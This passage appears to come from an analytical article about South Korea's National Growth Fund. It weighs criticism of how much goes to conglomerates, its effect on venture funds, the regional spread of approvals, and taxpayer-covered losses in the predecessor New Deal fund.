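Critics from both main parties said that too much of the money goes to large companies, and the November approvals support them. Four of the five projects belong to big business groups: Hyundai's GPUs, a 1.1 trillion won loan to Korean Air for drones and air mobility, a 530 billion won loan to Doosan for chip-substrate materials, and 400 billion won of shares in HD Hydrogen, a fuel-cell subsidiary of the shipbuilder HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering. The fifth project, from the games developer NX3 Games, is to receive 95 billion won, about 2 percent of the total.

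A programme that builds factories and data centres will naturally spend most of its money on companies that can run them. The number of small companies it reaches would be a fairer test than their share of the money. The blind funds should also improve the balance, because they must invest partly in small and medium-sized companies.

Park Min-kyu, of the governing Democratic Party, argued that the National Growth Fund may be drawing investors away from smaller funds. The government also supports young companies through the Korea Fund of Funds, which invests in venture capital funds. Of 60 managers it had selected, 42 missed their first deadline for raising the rest of their money, and 23 had still not finished after an extension. Park Min-kyu said the managers selected by the National Growth Fund finished within three days, and he attributed the difference to the regulatory advantages that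 the FSC gives their investors.

This is plausible, since a bank choosing between two similar funds will prefer the one with a lower risk weight and an exemption from sanctions. But venture managers may have struggled in earlier years too, and Park Min-kyu's figures cover only one period. The argument would be much stronger if the proportion that missed their deadlines rose sharply after the National Growth Fund opened. The two programmes could instead help each other, as with NX3 Games, the first case in which the Fund of Funds found a company early and the National Growth Fund paid for its later growth.

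Song complained about the geographic distribution of the fund's money. The government wants at least 40 percent of it to go outside the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi province). The table shows Song's figures for the approved amounts and each region's approximate share of the population.

| Region | Share of approvals | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Capital region | 55.4 percent | About 50 percent |
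| Honam (south-west) | 28.7 percent | About 10 percent |
| Yeongnam (south-east) | 7.9 percent | About 25 percent |
| Rest of the country (the remainder) | 8.0 percent | About 15 percent |

The fund was meeting its target, with 44.6 percent outside the capital region. The gap between Honam and Yeongnam is much larger than the capital region's advantage, and it is politically sensitive because Honam mostly votes for the president's Democratic Party and Yeongnam for Song's People Power Party. A few large projects can explain much of the gap between Honam and Yeongnam, since Honam has the offshore wind farm and the national AI centre. Hyundai's data centre at Saemangeum, approved after the hearing, is also in Honam. Song also suspected the government of using the fund to avoid the usual feasibility study for the wind farm.

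The FSC's separate regional targets of 41.7 percent for 2026 and 43 percent for 2027 apply to lending and guarantees by four state financial institutions, not to the fund.

The regional target conflicts to some extent with the K-Nvidia project. Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage are all based in or near Seoul, so funding them lowers the regional share, while funding a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs in Haenam or Saemangeum raises it. The conflict is small for now because the start-ups receive little of the total. It would grow if the government moved money out of loans and into chip designers. Officials should then measure the regional target on infrastructure and factories alone.

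### Losses that taxpayers cover

Park Jun-tae's last objection was to the fund sold to the public. He said that the FSC should warn people about risk but had promoted the product by citing how quickly it sold out and the state's promise to absorb losses. He also gave new figures on its predecessor, the National Participation New Deal Fund. Of 17 sub-funds that had reached the end of their term and closed, 8 had lost a total of about 20.5 billion won, of which the state covered 13.93 billion, or 68 percent.

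The figures support two criticisms. Taxpayers paid most of the losses, as Park Jun-tae said, and other investors were not fully protected, because they still bore about 6.6 billion won. The figures leave out any profits from the other nine sub-funds, so they do not measure the New Deal fund's overall performance. Lee's general reply that public money was there to draw private investment into future industries explains why the state takes part, but not why it should advertise the loss cover.

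The FSC's handling of information about the new fund strengthens the complaint. 뉴스토마토's *(단독)국민성장펀드 2차 앞두고…당국 "1차 손실방어 현황 필요하면 공개* (2026) reports that the published unit price already includes the state's first-loss money. When the price is close to its starting value of 1,000 won, investors therefore may not see losses that the state has absorbed. Son confirmed that some sub-funds had lost money and said the regulator had no reason to conceal the details and would release them if necessary.

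The first management report was unlikely to appear before the second offering went on sale on 30 September. New buyers could see the price, but not how much of the first fund's protection its losses had already used up. The FSC could fix this by publishing each sub-fund's investment value before any state support and its remaining first-loss money every month.
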